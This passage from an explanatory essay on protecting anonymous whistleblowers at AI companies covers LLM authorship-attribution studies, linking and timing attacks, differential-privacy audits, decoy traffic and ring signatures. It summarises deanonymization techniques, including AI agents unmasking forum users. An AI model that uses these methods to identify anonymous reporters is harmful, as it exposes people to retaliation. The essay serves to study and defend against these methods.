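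Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested a situation closer to an employer's. They took conversations between software developers and AI coding assistants, treated the older ones as known, and tried to match newer, unsigned ones to the same people. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 known developers, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of the developers who were not in the known group. The texts were short, with a median of 58 words. But matching any one of many conversations is easier than matching a particular one, and a developer's requests may look alike because they concern the same project. On a broader collection of chatbot conversations, with 500 to 1,500 known users, the success rate was at most about 10%.

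A short list of suspects does not help an observer much if they all resemble each other. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors from the same field. The better model ranked the real author first in 42% of cases, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers got 11%, which is worse than guessing, so the human comparison deserves little weight. Gloire and Mitra also measured the smallest group of candidates to which the model assigned half of its total probability, which is close to an anonymity set. This group averaged about two of the five names and contained the real author 62% of the time. When the other candidates' work was more similar to the real author's, the group grew to 2.8 names and contained the real author 51% of the time, about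 as often as a random draw of that many names would.

The forty testers at Larkfield work on the same tests and use the same jargon, so they may be similarly hard to tell apart. However, Gloire and Mitra used older models and gave them no samples of the candidates' writing. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) report the least alarming results in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*. They tested three small open models on blog posts, and the best was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, barely above chance. But in that test the models were given only a label for each blogger, with nothing to connect it to a style. They did better with writing samples or other information about each blogger's style.

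None of these experiments used real reports from inside a company, so their percentages don't give Mara's chance of being identified. They do show that an employer with samples of its staff's writing has more evidence than the stranger in Desai and colleagues' main test. On public texts, when Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. That accuracy could tempt a manager to trust its answers, but about one in eight of the people it named had not written the text.

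### Why rewriting helps only partly

A reporter can disguise their writing style, perhaps by having a model rewrite the report, and this works to a degree. In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), rewriting aimed at each author's habits reduced the score of authorship-detection systems on blogs and reviews by 60–70%. Desai and colleagues found a similar drop for private peer reviews, from about 41% correct to 15%, but a much smaller one for scientific papers. In a set of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Claude Opus 5.5, the model identified the writer of 32 before rewriting and of 27.5 on average afterwards. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made almost no difference to how well they could match developers.

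One reason for the uneven results is that style is only part of what identifies people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on what people said. The researchers compiled profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from the users' posts, removed names and links, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent identified 67% of them, and nine in ten of the names it gave were correct. All 338 had linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people trying to hide, and the agent had a whole posting history to work from. The same method still identified 9 of 33 scientists from single interviews about their research, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

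Removing names from the text does not guarantee anonymity. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interview transcripts from public information about real people. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts, and at least one of their attacking systems still identified the subject in 85% of cases.

Rewriting can therefore protect Mara from a reader who knows her writing style, but not from one who knows what information she had. A paraphrase still has to say that a particular test is unfinished, and that fact alone narrows the possible reporters to forty people. If she rewrites the report with an AI assistant that Larkfield provides, the company may also end up with a copy of her first draft.

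### How anonymity shrinks after the report is sent

Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that an attacker forgets nothing, and conclude that the anonymity set for a given report can shrink but never grow. If Larkfield hires 500 people next month, they do not join Mara's set, because nobody will suspect them of writing a report before they arrived. But information that rules people out can turn up at any time. The manager may learn that half of the testers were at a conference that day. Mara may answer an investigator's question through the form and mention something that only five people had seen. She may also send a second report that someone connects to the first.

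Suspicion can become more evenly spread when the set shrinks. Suppose the manager thought there was a 50% chance that Tom wrote the report, and Tom then proves that he was in hospital. The set falls from 40 to 39, but the entropy rises from 3.6 bits to 5.3 because the manager now suspects everyone left equally. Anonymity has improved by the average measure, even though Mara's probability has doubled from 1.3% to 2.6%. Hansen and Tschofenig allow for false information as another exception to the rule that observers only become better informed. A rumour that Tom wrote the report makes Mara safer while people believe it, but increases suspicion of Tom.

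The observer's tools can improve too. Pfitzmann and Hansen use the word "robustness" for how well anonymity holds up when conditions change, such as when a stronger attacker appears. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 17% of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, named 31%. A report that no model can attribute today may be easy to attribute in two years, and by then Mara may have published more for a model to learn from. Larkfield could reduce this risk by deleting the text once the investigation ends, but the EU's record-keeping rules may delay that, and Mara can't know whether her manager kept a copy.

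## Unlinkability: connecting one report to another, or to what follows it

Suppose Mara reports the unfinished test in March and something else in June. Each report might be safe by itself, but together they may expose her if someone can tell that one person wrote both. *Unlinkability* means that an observer can't tell whether two items, such as two reports, are connected.

Pfitzmann and Hansen define unlinkability much as they define anonymity. Items are unlinkable if the attacker "cannot sufficiently distinguish" whether they are related. In their example, two messages from the same group of senders are unlinkable if the attacker's probability that they share a sender is close to one divided by the number of senders. For two reports that any of the forty testers could have written, that probability is 1/40, or 2.5%. If Mara's manager notices the same odd grammatical mistake in both, he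 might raise his estimate to 60%. The reports are then linkable, but he still has forty suspects, so they are also still anonymous.

If the manager later learns who wrote one of two linked reports, he also knows who wrote the other. For example, a signed complaint about canteen hygiene could reveal who wrote an unsigned one about a model release if both came from the same mailbox.

### Case numbers and mailboxes

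When Mara submits her report through the vendor's form, she receives a case number and chooses a password. She can log in later to read and answer the compliance team's questions. The case number is a *pseudonym*, a lasting label other than her name that ties messages to one unnamed person. The password stops anyone else from writing under that label.

Some label of this kind is hard to avoid. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that complete anonymity and unlinkability "would prevent any useful two-way communication", because the recipient would have nowhere to send a reply. They also warn that "pseudonymous" only describes a mechanism, so a vendor that advertises pseudonymous reporting has told Mara that she will get a label, but not how hard it would be to trace that label to her. If the vendor numbers its cases in order instead of using random strings, the label also shows roughly when Mara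 opened the mailbox.

Mara has to decide in June whether to use her old case number or open a new mailbox. A label that she uses for only one report leaves her as anonymous as having no label, while keeping the same label across reports lets her build a reputation. For example, sources use SecureDrop, an open-source system, to send documents to journalists. *Crypto-Book*, a 2014 paper on anonymous online identities, explains that a journalist who can see what a source sent earlier under the same codename can better judge whether a new document is authentic.

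A middle course is to use a separate label for each recipient. If Larkfield followed principle 2 of the 2024 letter, Mara could have one mailbox with the board, another with the regulator and a third with the independent organisation. The recipients could not connect her reports by comparing case numbers, though they could easily do so by comparing the text if she sent all three the same report.

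If Mara is unsure, she should open a new mailbox. She can link her reports later by quoting the old case number in the new mailbox, but she can't unlink them once a recipient has seen them together.

The operator of the server that holds Mara's mailbox can see each time someone logs in to it, even if the compliance team sees only the messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which develops SecureDrop, wants to remove this link. Its *Introducing SecureDrop Protocol* describes a new design that needs no accounts, prevents tracking of the flow of messages, and limits the metadata a server can collect. The journalist will still be able to connect messages that plainly belong to one conversation.

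### Two facts and one author

In March, 40 people knew about the unfinished test. In June, Mara reports that Larkfield concealed a leak of customer data, which 25 people knew about, including her. An executive who wants to find the author gets lists of who knew each fact. If he can't link the reports, he has 40 suspects for one and 25 for the other. If he knows the same person wrote both, he can narrow his suspects to the people on both lists.

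How many people that leaves depends on the overlap. Leaving Mara aside, Larkfield has 1,999 staff, of whom 39 knew about the test and 24 knew about the leak. Suppose that access to the two facts was independent, so that the 24 are in effect a random draw from the 1,999. Each of them then has a 1,960/1,999 chance, or about 98%, of not being on the first list. The chance that none of them is on it is approximately

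(1,960/1,999)²⁴ ≈ 0.62

So there is a 62% chance that Mara is the only candidate, a 30% chance that one other person is on both lists, and an 8% chance that two or more others are. Together, the two reports have probably identified her, even though each had dozens of possible authors.

Even an uncertain link can point to the author. Suppose Mara is the only person on both lists, and the executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the same person wrote both reports. If so, she wrote the first one, and if not, she is still one of forty people who might have. His probability that she wrote it is therefore about 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/40, or 51%.

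In a real company, access to information is not independent, because people learn things in teams. If the leak happened on the testers' own systems, all 25 people who knew about it might be testers. Linking the reports would then reduce the set from 40 to 25, a much smaller loss. If ten of the other 24 were testers, 11 candidates would remain. But shared access can also make Mara easier to identify. If only the sales department knew about the leak, and she heard of it from a friend there, she is almost certainly the only tester who knew, and the 62% is too low.

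Before Mara links two reports, she can try to name other people who knew both facts. If she can name a dozen, the link does little to identify her. If she can't think of anyone, she should assume she is the only one.

### Links through timing

The series of times at which someone uses a mailbox can also identify them. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) describes a blogger, Alice, who exposes corruption in her city under a pseudonym. She connects through Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit, and never mentions anything personal. An administrator at the local internet provider notes when each post appeared and looks up which customers were online then. There may be thousands each time, but everyone except Alice is likely to be offline for at least one of the posts, so the administrator can rule out customers until only she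 is left.

The same method would work at Larkfield. Suppose the form works only on the office network, and the vendor has disguised its traffic so that the IT department can't see who is using the form. IT can still see which testers were online each time a message reached the mailbox. If each of the other 39 testers is online 70% of the time, independently of the others, about seven of them will have been online for all of Mara's first five messages, and about one for all of her first ten, a number that an investigation with follow-up questions could easily reach.

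*Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon* (Wolinsky et al., 2013) reports that law enforcement regularly uses similar reasoning. It cites the affair between the CIA director David Petraeus and his biographer Paula Broadwell, in which comparisons of hotel guest lists, IP addresses and email accounts revealed who was involved.

Days without a report can also help identify the author. Suppose the manager has narrowed the author down to Mara or Tom, with equal probability, and the author usually has something to send on half of all days. Mara then goes on holiday for three days without her laptop while Tom is at work, and the mailbox receives nothing. This silence was certain if Mara is the author, but had only a one in eight chance (0.5³) if Tom is. By Wolinsky and colleagues' formula for this situation, the manager should now be 89% sure that the author is Mara.

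Their proposed defence, Buddies, constantly simulates the attack on its own users. If releasing a message would leave too few people who could have written it, Buddies holds it back until enough others are online. It can also release messages at fixed intervals, such as once a day, which hides an author among everyone who connected that day. In simulations based on records of online chat, Buddies could keep groups large enough to be useful, but communication was somewhat slower. If everybody else leaves for good, Buddies has to either expose the last user or stop them from posting.

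A hotline vendor could adopt the simplest part of this by delivering messages once a day or once a week. That would slow investigations, but most can stand a day's delay.

Wolinsky and colleagues count the people who were online for every message, and treat the number as a rough measure of *plausible deniability*, an accused person's ability to point out that the evidence fits many others equally well. They concede that this defence is weak when the accuser, like Mara's manager, doesn't have to prove guilt.

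### What the recipient gains from a link

Links between reports are dangerous, but they are also useful. The compliance team needs them to ask Mara which test was unfinished, or to send her the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to give. Links can also reveal patterns. Three reports of a skipped test, on three different models, may look unrelated. If they come from one mailbox, the reader can ask whether the author sees a common cause, and can give the third report more weight if the first two proved correct. Links also prevent double counting, which would undermine a public tally like the one Saunders had in mind.

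The links between reports that are most useful to a recipient tend to be the most dangerous to the reporter. Someone who connects facts from several parts of a company can show a pattern that nobody else has seen, but for the same reason may be the only person who could have written the reports. A second report about the same test adds little to the pattern and hardly narrows the list of possible reporters.

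The vendor could tell the independent organisation how many mailboxes raised a concern without revealing which reports came from which mailbox, though one person can open several mailboxes. Linkable signatures, which can prove that an unnamed reporter is an insider, can also show that two reports share an author without naming her. Neither method makes it harder to narrow down who the author is for an observer who knows that two particular reports are linked and can read both.

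### When the response gives the reporter away

So far the observer has seen the reports, or at least their timing. Suppose instead that Mara sends a single report to an outside auditor, which doesn't tell Larkfield that the report exists. Two weeks later the auditor's inspectors arrive. If Larkfield has not had an inspection for years, its executives may conclude that somebody complained, and ask who had reason to.

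In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) try to limit what the executives can infer. Their auditor oversees several targets, which might be companies, or teams and products within a company. At regular intervals, it collects any new reports and chooses one target to inspect. The employer sees only the sequence of choices, but Richter and Kusner assume it also knows the auditor's method and every other report, so the only thing it doesn't know is whether one particular report was made.

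If the auditor always inspects the target with the most reports, Mara has no protection. With 50 targets and no other reports, her report raises the chance of an inspection at Larkfield from 1 in 50 to certainty. The auditor can protect her by choosing partly at random, so that an inspection could have happened without her report.

The guarantee they require comes from *differential privacy*, a mathematical standard for limiting how much one person's data can affect what others see. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that Mara files her report in one of them. The auditor's method satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set A of possible inspection sequences,

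Pr(A with the report) ≤ Pr(A without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two worlds swapped. In the general form, (ε, δ), the probability on the right is multiplied by e^ε, which equals 1 when ε is 0. In words, whatever pattern of inspections the employer treats as a sign that Mara reported, her report can make that pattern more likely by at most δ.

### How much the employer can learn

Suppose the manager believes with probability π that Mara reported, and decides on a rule for guessing from the inspections. Let t be the chance that his rule accuses her if she did report, and f the chance that it accuses her if she didn't. The definition guarantees that t − f is at most δ. His chance of guessing correctly is

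πt + (1 − π)(1 − f)

Without looking at the inspections, he would do best to guess whichever possibility he thought more likely. If π is at most one half, he would guess that she didn't report, and be right with probability 1 − π. His advantage from watching the auditor is the difference:

πt − (1 − π)f ≤ π(t − f) ≤ πδ

The first step works because 1 − π is at least as large as π. If π is more than one half, the same argument gives a limit of (1 − π)δ. Both limits are largest when π is one half, so the advantage is at most δ/2.

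If δ = 0.1, a manager who thought it was 50–50 whether Mara reported can raise his accuracy to at most 55%. One who thought there was a 10% chance would be right 90% of the time just by assuming she didn't, and watching the inspections can raise that to at most 91%. Watching for longer doesn't raise these limits, because they cover the whole sequence of inspections.

More reports do raise them. If Mara files three, the worlds with and without her differ by three reports. Getting from one world to the other takes three steps, one per report, and each step adds δ. The guarantee therefore weakens to 3δ = 0.3, and the maximum advantage rises to 0.15, so the manager who started at 50% can reach 65%. This holds even if the auditor doesn't know that the three reports share an author. To keep Mara's risk at 5 percentage points over three reports, the auditor would have to set δ at about 0.033.

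The δ/2 limit is an average over everything the auditor might do, and Mara may care more about one outcome. Suppose Larkfield's chance of an inspection is 2% without her report and 12% with it. The difference is 0.1, which is within the limit, but an inspection is six times as likely if she reported. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance that she reported should be 86% sure once he sees the inspectors arrive. His overall accuracy is still only 55%, because usually nobody comes and he learns very little. Mara is therefore most exposed when she gets the inspection she wanted. A limit on ε, with δ at zero, would cap the ratio between the two chances, but (0, δ)-differential privacy does not.

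### Randomising the choice or the count

The figures of 2% and 12% come from the simplest method, *randomised response*. Statisticians devised it for surveys with embarrassing questions, and economists later applied it to whistleblowing. In Richter and Kusner's version, the auditor inspects a target chosen entirely at random with probability p, and otherwise inspects the one with the most reports.

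They prove that randomised response can never do much better than ignoring the reports. Suppose there are C targets and Mara's report on Larkfield is the only one. Larkfield's chance of an inspection is 1/C without her report and (1 − p) + p/C with it, where p is the probability that the auditor chooses at random. The difference is (1 − p)(1 − 1/C), and privacy requires this to be no more than δ. The auditor therefore has to choose at random most of the time, and the same p applies however many reports come in later. With 50 targets, an auditor who ignores all reports misses the most-reported target 98% of the time. With randomised response and δ = 0.1, the auditor still misses it at least 88% of the time, even if Larkfield has 500 reports against it and no other target has any.

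Richter and Kusner instead randomise the counts, not the choice. For each target, the auditor counts the reports since its last inspection, adds random noise, and inspects the target with the highest noisy count. After an inspection, that target's count restarts from zero with fresh noise. Mara's report enters only one counter, and the auditor chooses using only the noisy counts, so if each counter satisfies the privacy guarantee, the sequence of inspections does too. The noise hides any single report but not a large lead in reports. It grows very slowly with the number of decisions T, in proportion to √(log T), so the auditor can plan for a long period without the noise overwhelming the counts.

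Their simulations support this. In the first, one target led the others by between 0 and 128 reports. As the lead grew, the counting method missed that target less and less often, while randomised response hardly improved. In the second, 50 targets received reports over 1,000 decisions, with δ = 0.1. One target averaged one report per decision and the others 0.2 each. The counting method performed similarly to an auditor who always inspects the most-reported target, and much better than randomised response.

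However, a target needs a large lead to be chosen reliably. With those settings, the noise on a count after 1,000 decisions has a standard deviation of about 13 reports. A target that led 49 others by 30 reports would be chosen only about half the time, but with a lead of 60 it would almost always be chosen. The second simulation generated more than 10,000 reports. The AI industry seems unlikely to produce that many about safety, and dividing the companies into teams would leave even fewer per target.

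If Mara's report is the only one, the counting method raises Larkfield's chance of an inspection from 2% to somewhere between 2% and 3%. That hides her much better than randomised response does, because the manager could infer very little from an inspection, but it also means her report achieves very little. A better method can't remove this trade-off, because the definition limits the effect of a report as well as the leak. With δ = 0.1, no method can let one report raise the chance of an inspection by more than 10 percentage points. An auditor that wants to act at once on a single credible warning about a dangerous release has to give up this protection or find another explanation for the visit.

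### What the guarantee assumes

Richter and Kusner's scheme relies on the auditor to keep the reports secret, so it fails if one of the auditor's employees tells Larkfield about the report. Richter and Kusner suggest that randomising each report before the auditor receives it could remove the need for this trust, but they did not build a method for doing so and had no data from real audits.

The employer must learn nothing from the inspection except that it happened. If the inspectors arrive at Larkfield and immediately ask for the records of the unfinished test, the manager learns what the report was about and again has forty suspects. Richter and Kusner explicitly exclude such narrow inspections, along with leaked access logs and retaliation based on other information. To stay within the guarantee, inspectors would have to examine the same broad range of matters on every visit and come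 across the test while doing so.

The guarantee does not change existing suspicion, and neither would a perfect channel. Mara also cannot tell from one inspection, or from the lack of one, whether the auditor followed the method, because almost any choice is consistent with it.

### Hiding that anyone reported

Larkfield's network administrator in the earlier example saw that Mara's laptop had connected to the form, so he didn't need to read her report or see an inspection. To hide from him, Mara needs *undetectability*, which Pfitzmann and Hansen define as an attacker's inability to tell whether something exists. Unlike anonymity, which hides who sent a report that the observer knows about, undetectability hides the fact that a report was sent. It can protect Mara only from outsiders, since the recipient knows that a report has arrived. Pfitzmann and Hansen use *unobservability* to mean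 that outsiders can't detect the message and the people involved can't identify one another.

The usual method is to surround real messages with dummy ones. *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) proposed doing this with online advertising. Its design, AdLeaks, addresses the problem that merely visiting a whistleblowing site, or using software such as Tor, can make someone a suspect. Advertisements on ordinary websites carry a small program that makes every reader's browser encrypt a zero and send it to AdLeaks. A whistleblower installs a modified browser that sends an encrypted piece of a document instead. Good encryption makes the two look alike, so someone who records all the traffic sees millions of browsers behaving the same way.

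AdLeaks then has to find a few real pieces among millions of zeros. Its encryption lets a server combine many messages, without decrypting them, into one that decrypts to their sum. Adding zeros changes nothing, so if a batch contains exactly one real piece, that piece comes out intact. If it contains two, they garble each other and both are lost. The whistleblower's software therefore encodes the document with some redundancy, so AdLeaks can rebuild it from whichever pieces get through.

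Watching Mara's traffic gives an observer of the network no information about whether she is a whistleblower. This is stronger protection than hiding her among the people who used a reporting form, because every reader of the participating sites sends the same kind of message. But sending is slow. Roth and colleagues estimated that a 2-megabyte file would take about 21 days at 50 transmissions a day. Each transmission carries about 2,300 bytes, though, so a one-page report like Mara's could arrive within a day or so.

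Roth and colleagues also found an attack that relies on whether AdLeaks publishes a document. An attacker prepares one so newsworthy that AdLeaks would be sure to publish it, and mixes a suspect's encrypted traffic into it before submitting it. If the suspect was sending only zeros, the document arrives intact and AdLeaks publishes it, but real data garbles the document and nothing appears. The missing story exposes the suspect as a whistleblower, much as an inspection might expose Mara. A second layer of encryption prevents this attack, unless the attacker controls one of the servers that combine the messages.

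The weakest point is the modified browser, because obtaining it reveals an intention to use it. To disguise this, Roth and colleagues suggested giving the software away on discs with magazines, or hiding pieces of it in the advertisements and printing the short program needed to assemble them in newspapers or on T-shirts. They assumed that whistleblowers would use private computers that their employers can't get into. AdLeaks, which remained a research prototype, also carries messages in only one direction, so nobody could ask Mara a question.

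Later designs kept the dummy messages and dealt with some of these problems. *Express* (2019) proposed that news organisations' websites should generate the dummy traffic for a private messaging system. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) put two-way messaging inside a news organisation's ordinary app, so that a source needs no suspicious software and every other reader provides cover. The Guardian has built this into its app. According to the University of Cambridge, the app regularly sends decoy messages whether or not the user is a source. The newspaper is reportedly pleased with the results (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*). This is evidence that sources are willing to use such a system, but not that the system has hidden them.

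Larkfield's vendor could copy the idea with an app that staff install on their own phones. The app would send one encrypted, fixed-length message every day, usually with no report in it. If all 2,000 staff installed it, an administrator watching the office network would see 2,000 phones doing the same thing and could no longer pick out Mara. If only the forty testers installed it, he would have forty suspects. In either case, her manager could still narrow the suspects to the forty testers by reading the report.

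## Proving that an unnamed reporter works at the company

If Mara's report reaches a regulator through a channel that reveals nothing about who sent it, the regulator can't tell whether it came from an employee or from someone who has only heard of Larkfield. Inspecting a company is expensive, so the regulator's staff will want some reason to believe that the author works there.

The second meaning of "verifiably anonymous" is that the reporter can prove she works at the company without revealing her name. This claim and "the channel cannot identify you" can each be true without the other. Tor can hide Mara's identity from the regulator, but it provides no evidence of where she works. An email from her Larkfield account proves where she works but also reveals her name. Even if she attaches a flawless anonymous proof of employment to her report, Larkfield's network administrator can still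 see her laptop connect to the form.

### The letter's unnamed signatories

Readers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had to trust that the six entries marked "Anonymous" represented six different people, and that each person had the job listed and had agreed to the text.

Neither the letter nor Saunders's commentary explains how anyone checked this. Axios reported only that about half the signatories were anonymous. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said that several current OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. That report doesn't mention a check either. It puts the number of current and former OpenAI employees in the group at nine, whereas the letter lists eleven. Perhaps two people joined late, but readers could not find out.

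The named signatories had probably worked with the unnamed ones, and they risked their reputations on the list, which is reasonable evidence that the entries were genuine. OpenAI's published response did not dispute the entries, but this adds little evidence because the company could hardly deny employing people whose names it didn't know.

Commentators still drew conclusions from the unnamed entries. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi found it "telling" that every current OpenAI employee who signed had stayed anonymous. The post also quoted another commentator who took their four signatures as an indication of how much dissent remained inside the company. Both conclusions depend on the four signers being real employees.

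The organisers of a later letter did claim to have checked. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, about half of them unnamed, and described all the signatories as verified current employees. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) attributed the claim of verification to the letter itself. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, so they probably couldn't rely on recognising signatories as colleagues. Readers had to take the checks on trust, and the unnamed signatories had to rely on whoever carried them out to keep their names secret.

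Personal acquaintance becomes less useful for confirming that people work at the company as their number grows. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reports on a letter about AI with over 1,000 unnamed signatures. Besides confirmation that the signers are employees, readers need some assurance that nobody signed more than once.

### Trusting a checker or a group manager

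The simplest solution is for someone the recipient trusts, such as a lawyer, to check Mara's badge, confirm that she works at Larkfield, and keep her name secret. This gives her confidentiality but not anonymity, because the person checking the badge learns who she is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how inspectors could check whether AI developers comply with a treaty, suggests other ways to confirm an employee's identity, such as looking at publications and social media or testing whether the person has the knowledge expected of the role. Inspectors could test Mara's knowledge without learning her name, but a former employee who now works for a competitor might also pass.

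In *How to Leak a Secret*, Rivest, Shamir and Tauman (2001) looked for a method that needs no such person. In their example, Bob, a cabinet minister, wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. If he signs the message with an ordinary digital signature, he proves that a minister wrote it but reveals which one. If he sends it unsigned through an anonymising relay, the journalist has no reason to believe it came from the cabinet.

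A *group signature*, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, partly solves this. A group manager gives every member a key. Anyone can check that a member signed a message, but the signatures of different members look alike to everyone except the manager. The manager can open a signature and name its author. If Larkfield issued the keys, it could identify Mara as soon as it saw her signed report, just as Bob's prime minister could if he controlled the manager.

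A group signature is better than a badge check if an outside body manages the group. The manager can give all 2,000 staff their keys in advance, so Mara doesn't have to approach anyone when she decides to report, and the manager doesn't need to see the report. But the manager can still open a signature to find out who signed, and a court could order it to do so.

### How a ring signature works

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman's solution was the *ring signature*, which has no manager. It relies on public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that anyone may know and a private key that they keep secret. Anyone can use the public key to turn a number x into a number y, but only the holder of the private key can work backwards from y to x.

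In a simplified version, suppose Mara wants to prove that the author of a report is one of three people: herself, Tom or their colleague Ines. A public formula turns the report's text into a target number, say 62. A valid signature contains one x for each person. Each person's public key turns their x into a y, and the three y values must add up to a number ending in 62. Mara picks Tom's and Ines's x at random and computes their y values, which come to 17 and 80. Her own y must be 65, because 17 + 80 + 65 = 162. She uses her private key to find the x that produces 65, and publishes all three x values. Anyone can recompute the y values and check the sum, but they can't tell which x was found with a private key.

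Simple addition isn't secure, though. Rivest and colleagues point out that any whole number is the sum of nine cubes and that some RSA keys, a common type of public key, work by cubing x. An outsider could therefore reach the target with nine such keys without knowing any private key. The real scheme replaces the sum with a chain of encryptions that loops back to its starting point. For a ring of r people in which Mara is number s, she takes the following steps:

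1. She lists the public keys P₁ to Pᵣ of all the members, including her own. She needs no permission or help from the others.
2. She computes an encryption key k from the text of the report with a public formula. Changing one word of the report would change k.
3. She picks a random starting value v.
4. For every member except herself, she picks a random xᵢ and computes yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ), where gᵢ is the function that member i's public key defines.
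5. She finds the one value of yₛ that satisfies the ring equation

   Eₖ(yᵣ ⊕ Eₖ(yᵣ₋₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Eₖ(y₁ ⊕ v)…)) = v

Here Eₖ means encryption with the key k, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Anyone who knows k can reverse each link of the chain, so she can work forwards from v at the start and backwards from v at the end until the two calculations meet at her position. The difference between the two results gives her yₛ.
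6. She uses her private key to work backwards from yₛ to xₛ. An outsider can't do this step, which is the only one that requires a private key.

The signature consists of the list of public keys, the value v and all the x values. To check it, the regulator computes k from the report and each y from its x, then confirms that the chain returns to v.

The signature is practical even for a large ring. Signing and checking take only one or two extra multiplications per member, but the signature grows with the ring because it includes every member's key. With 2,048-bit RSA keys, a signature from a ring of all 2,000 Larkfield staff would be about a megabyte.

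### What the regulator learns

The regulator learns that somebody who had one of the listed private keys signed exactly this text. It can't use the signature alone to guess the author with a better chance than 1 in r, or to tell whether two signatures have the same author. It also doesn't learn whether the other members know about the report or agree with it, since Mara can include Tom without asking him. Tom may resent being listed as a possible author of something he would never have signed.

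This anonymity doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. For a given report and starting value, the ring equation has a huge number of solutions, and each is equally likely whoever signs. So neither unlimited computing power nor a copy of every member's private key would help an observer identify the signer. The protection against forgery is weaker, because it depends on nobody breaking the underlying keys. If someone breaks RSA in ten years, they could forge new signatures from Larkfield's staff but still couldn't tell from the old signature that Mara made it.

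Rivest and colleagues also describe a version that lets the author come forward later. Mara generates the other members' x values from a secret seed instead of picking them at random. She can then prove that she wrote the report by publishing the seed, which could help her if Larkfield retaliates and she has to show a court that she was the reporter. But with this version, an attacker with enough computing power could search for the seed and identify her.

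None of this hides the delivery of the report, so Rivest and colleagues have Bob send his signed message through an anonymising relay.

### Linkable ring signatures

In a *linkable* ring signature, each signature also carries a tag that the signer's software computes from the private key. Two signatures made with the same key have the same tag, so a reader can tell that the same person made both, but not who that person is.

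Linkability is useful when the number of people matters. If the four current OpenAI employees had signed the 2024 letter with linkable signatures, using a ring of all current staff, four different tags would have shown that they used four different keys. An independent organisation could count concerned employees in the same way. *Crypto-Book* uses the tags mainly to stop one person from posing as many, and to let a website block an abusive user without knowing the user's name.

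Linkability is dangerous when two reports together point to one author, as Mara's reports about the test and the data leak would. Some designs limit the risk by computing the tag from both the key and a label for the occasion, so signatures on one open letter can be linked to each other but not to anything else.

The tag also lets an employer find the author in two ways that an ordinary ring signature doesn't. If Larkfield has a copy of Mara's private key, it can compute her tag and compare it with the one on the report. Otherwise, it could ask all forty testers to sign a harmless sentence under the same label and look for the matching tag. Tom could clear himself by signing, but Mara would have to refuse or be exposed.

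Some ring signatures are designed to let an authority identify the signer. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) proposes a whistleblowing system that can "track malicious whistleblowers". Whoever holds that power must decide which reports are malicious, and an executive accused by Mara will probably say that hers is. *PLATRS* (2026), a linkable design for blockchains with restricted membership, puts encrypted information about the signer's key in each signature so that signers can be held accountable. A vendor's claim to use "ring signatures" is therefore not enough to show that nobody can identify the signer.

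### Who controls the list of keys

A ring signature proves only that the author holds one of the keys on a list, so someone has to ensure that those keys belong to Larkfield's staff. If Larkfield compiles the list, it could add a key of its own and send the regulator false reports from an apparent insider, perhaps to discredit the real ones. It could also pad the list with keys that belong to nobody. Mara would then think she was one of forty possible authors, when Larkfield knew the other thirty-nine did not exist.

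*Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford, 2012) describes the same weakness in its system for anonymous group messages. A user is hidden only among the honest members, so a single honest member in a group of conspirators has no meaningful anonymity.

Mara has some protection because she assembles the ring herself and can leave out keys whose owners she has never heard of. *Ring Signatures* (Bender, Katz and Morselli, 2005) notes that assembling the ring gives signers fine control over how anonymous each signature is. A single public list would help too, because each employee could check their own entry and those of the colleagues they know. But a newcomer can't vouch for 2,000 names, and the regulator would need evidence from outside the company to vouch for any of them.

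*Crypto-Book* reduced the dependence on any one issuer. After a social network confirmed a user's account, several independently run servers each gave the user one part of a private key. Nobody could assemble the key without all the parts, so one honest server was enough to keep it secret. The social network could still impersonate its users, so the design also allowed keys that required accounts on two networks.

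Collecting a key can also identify a reporter. If Mara fetches hers at 4:00 and a signed report arrives at 4:10, whoever controls the server can guess who sent it. *Crypto-Book* let a user anonymously request invitations for a whole group, herself included, so an invitation didn't reveal who had requested it. Larkfield could avoid the problem more simply by having everyone set up a key on their first day.

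### How large the ring should be

The 1-in-r limit assumes that the reader knows nothing else about the members. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a survey of software for the purpose, demonstrates this with a message that either its author or Edward Snowden must have signed. The mathematics gives each a 50% chance, but the author concedes that any reader would guess correctly who signed it.

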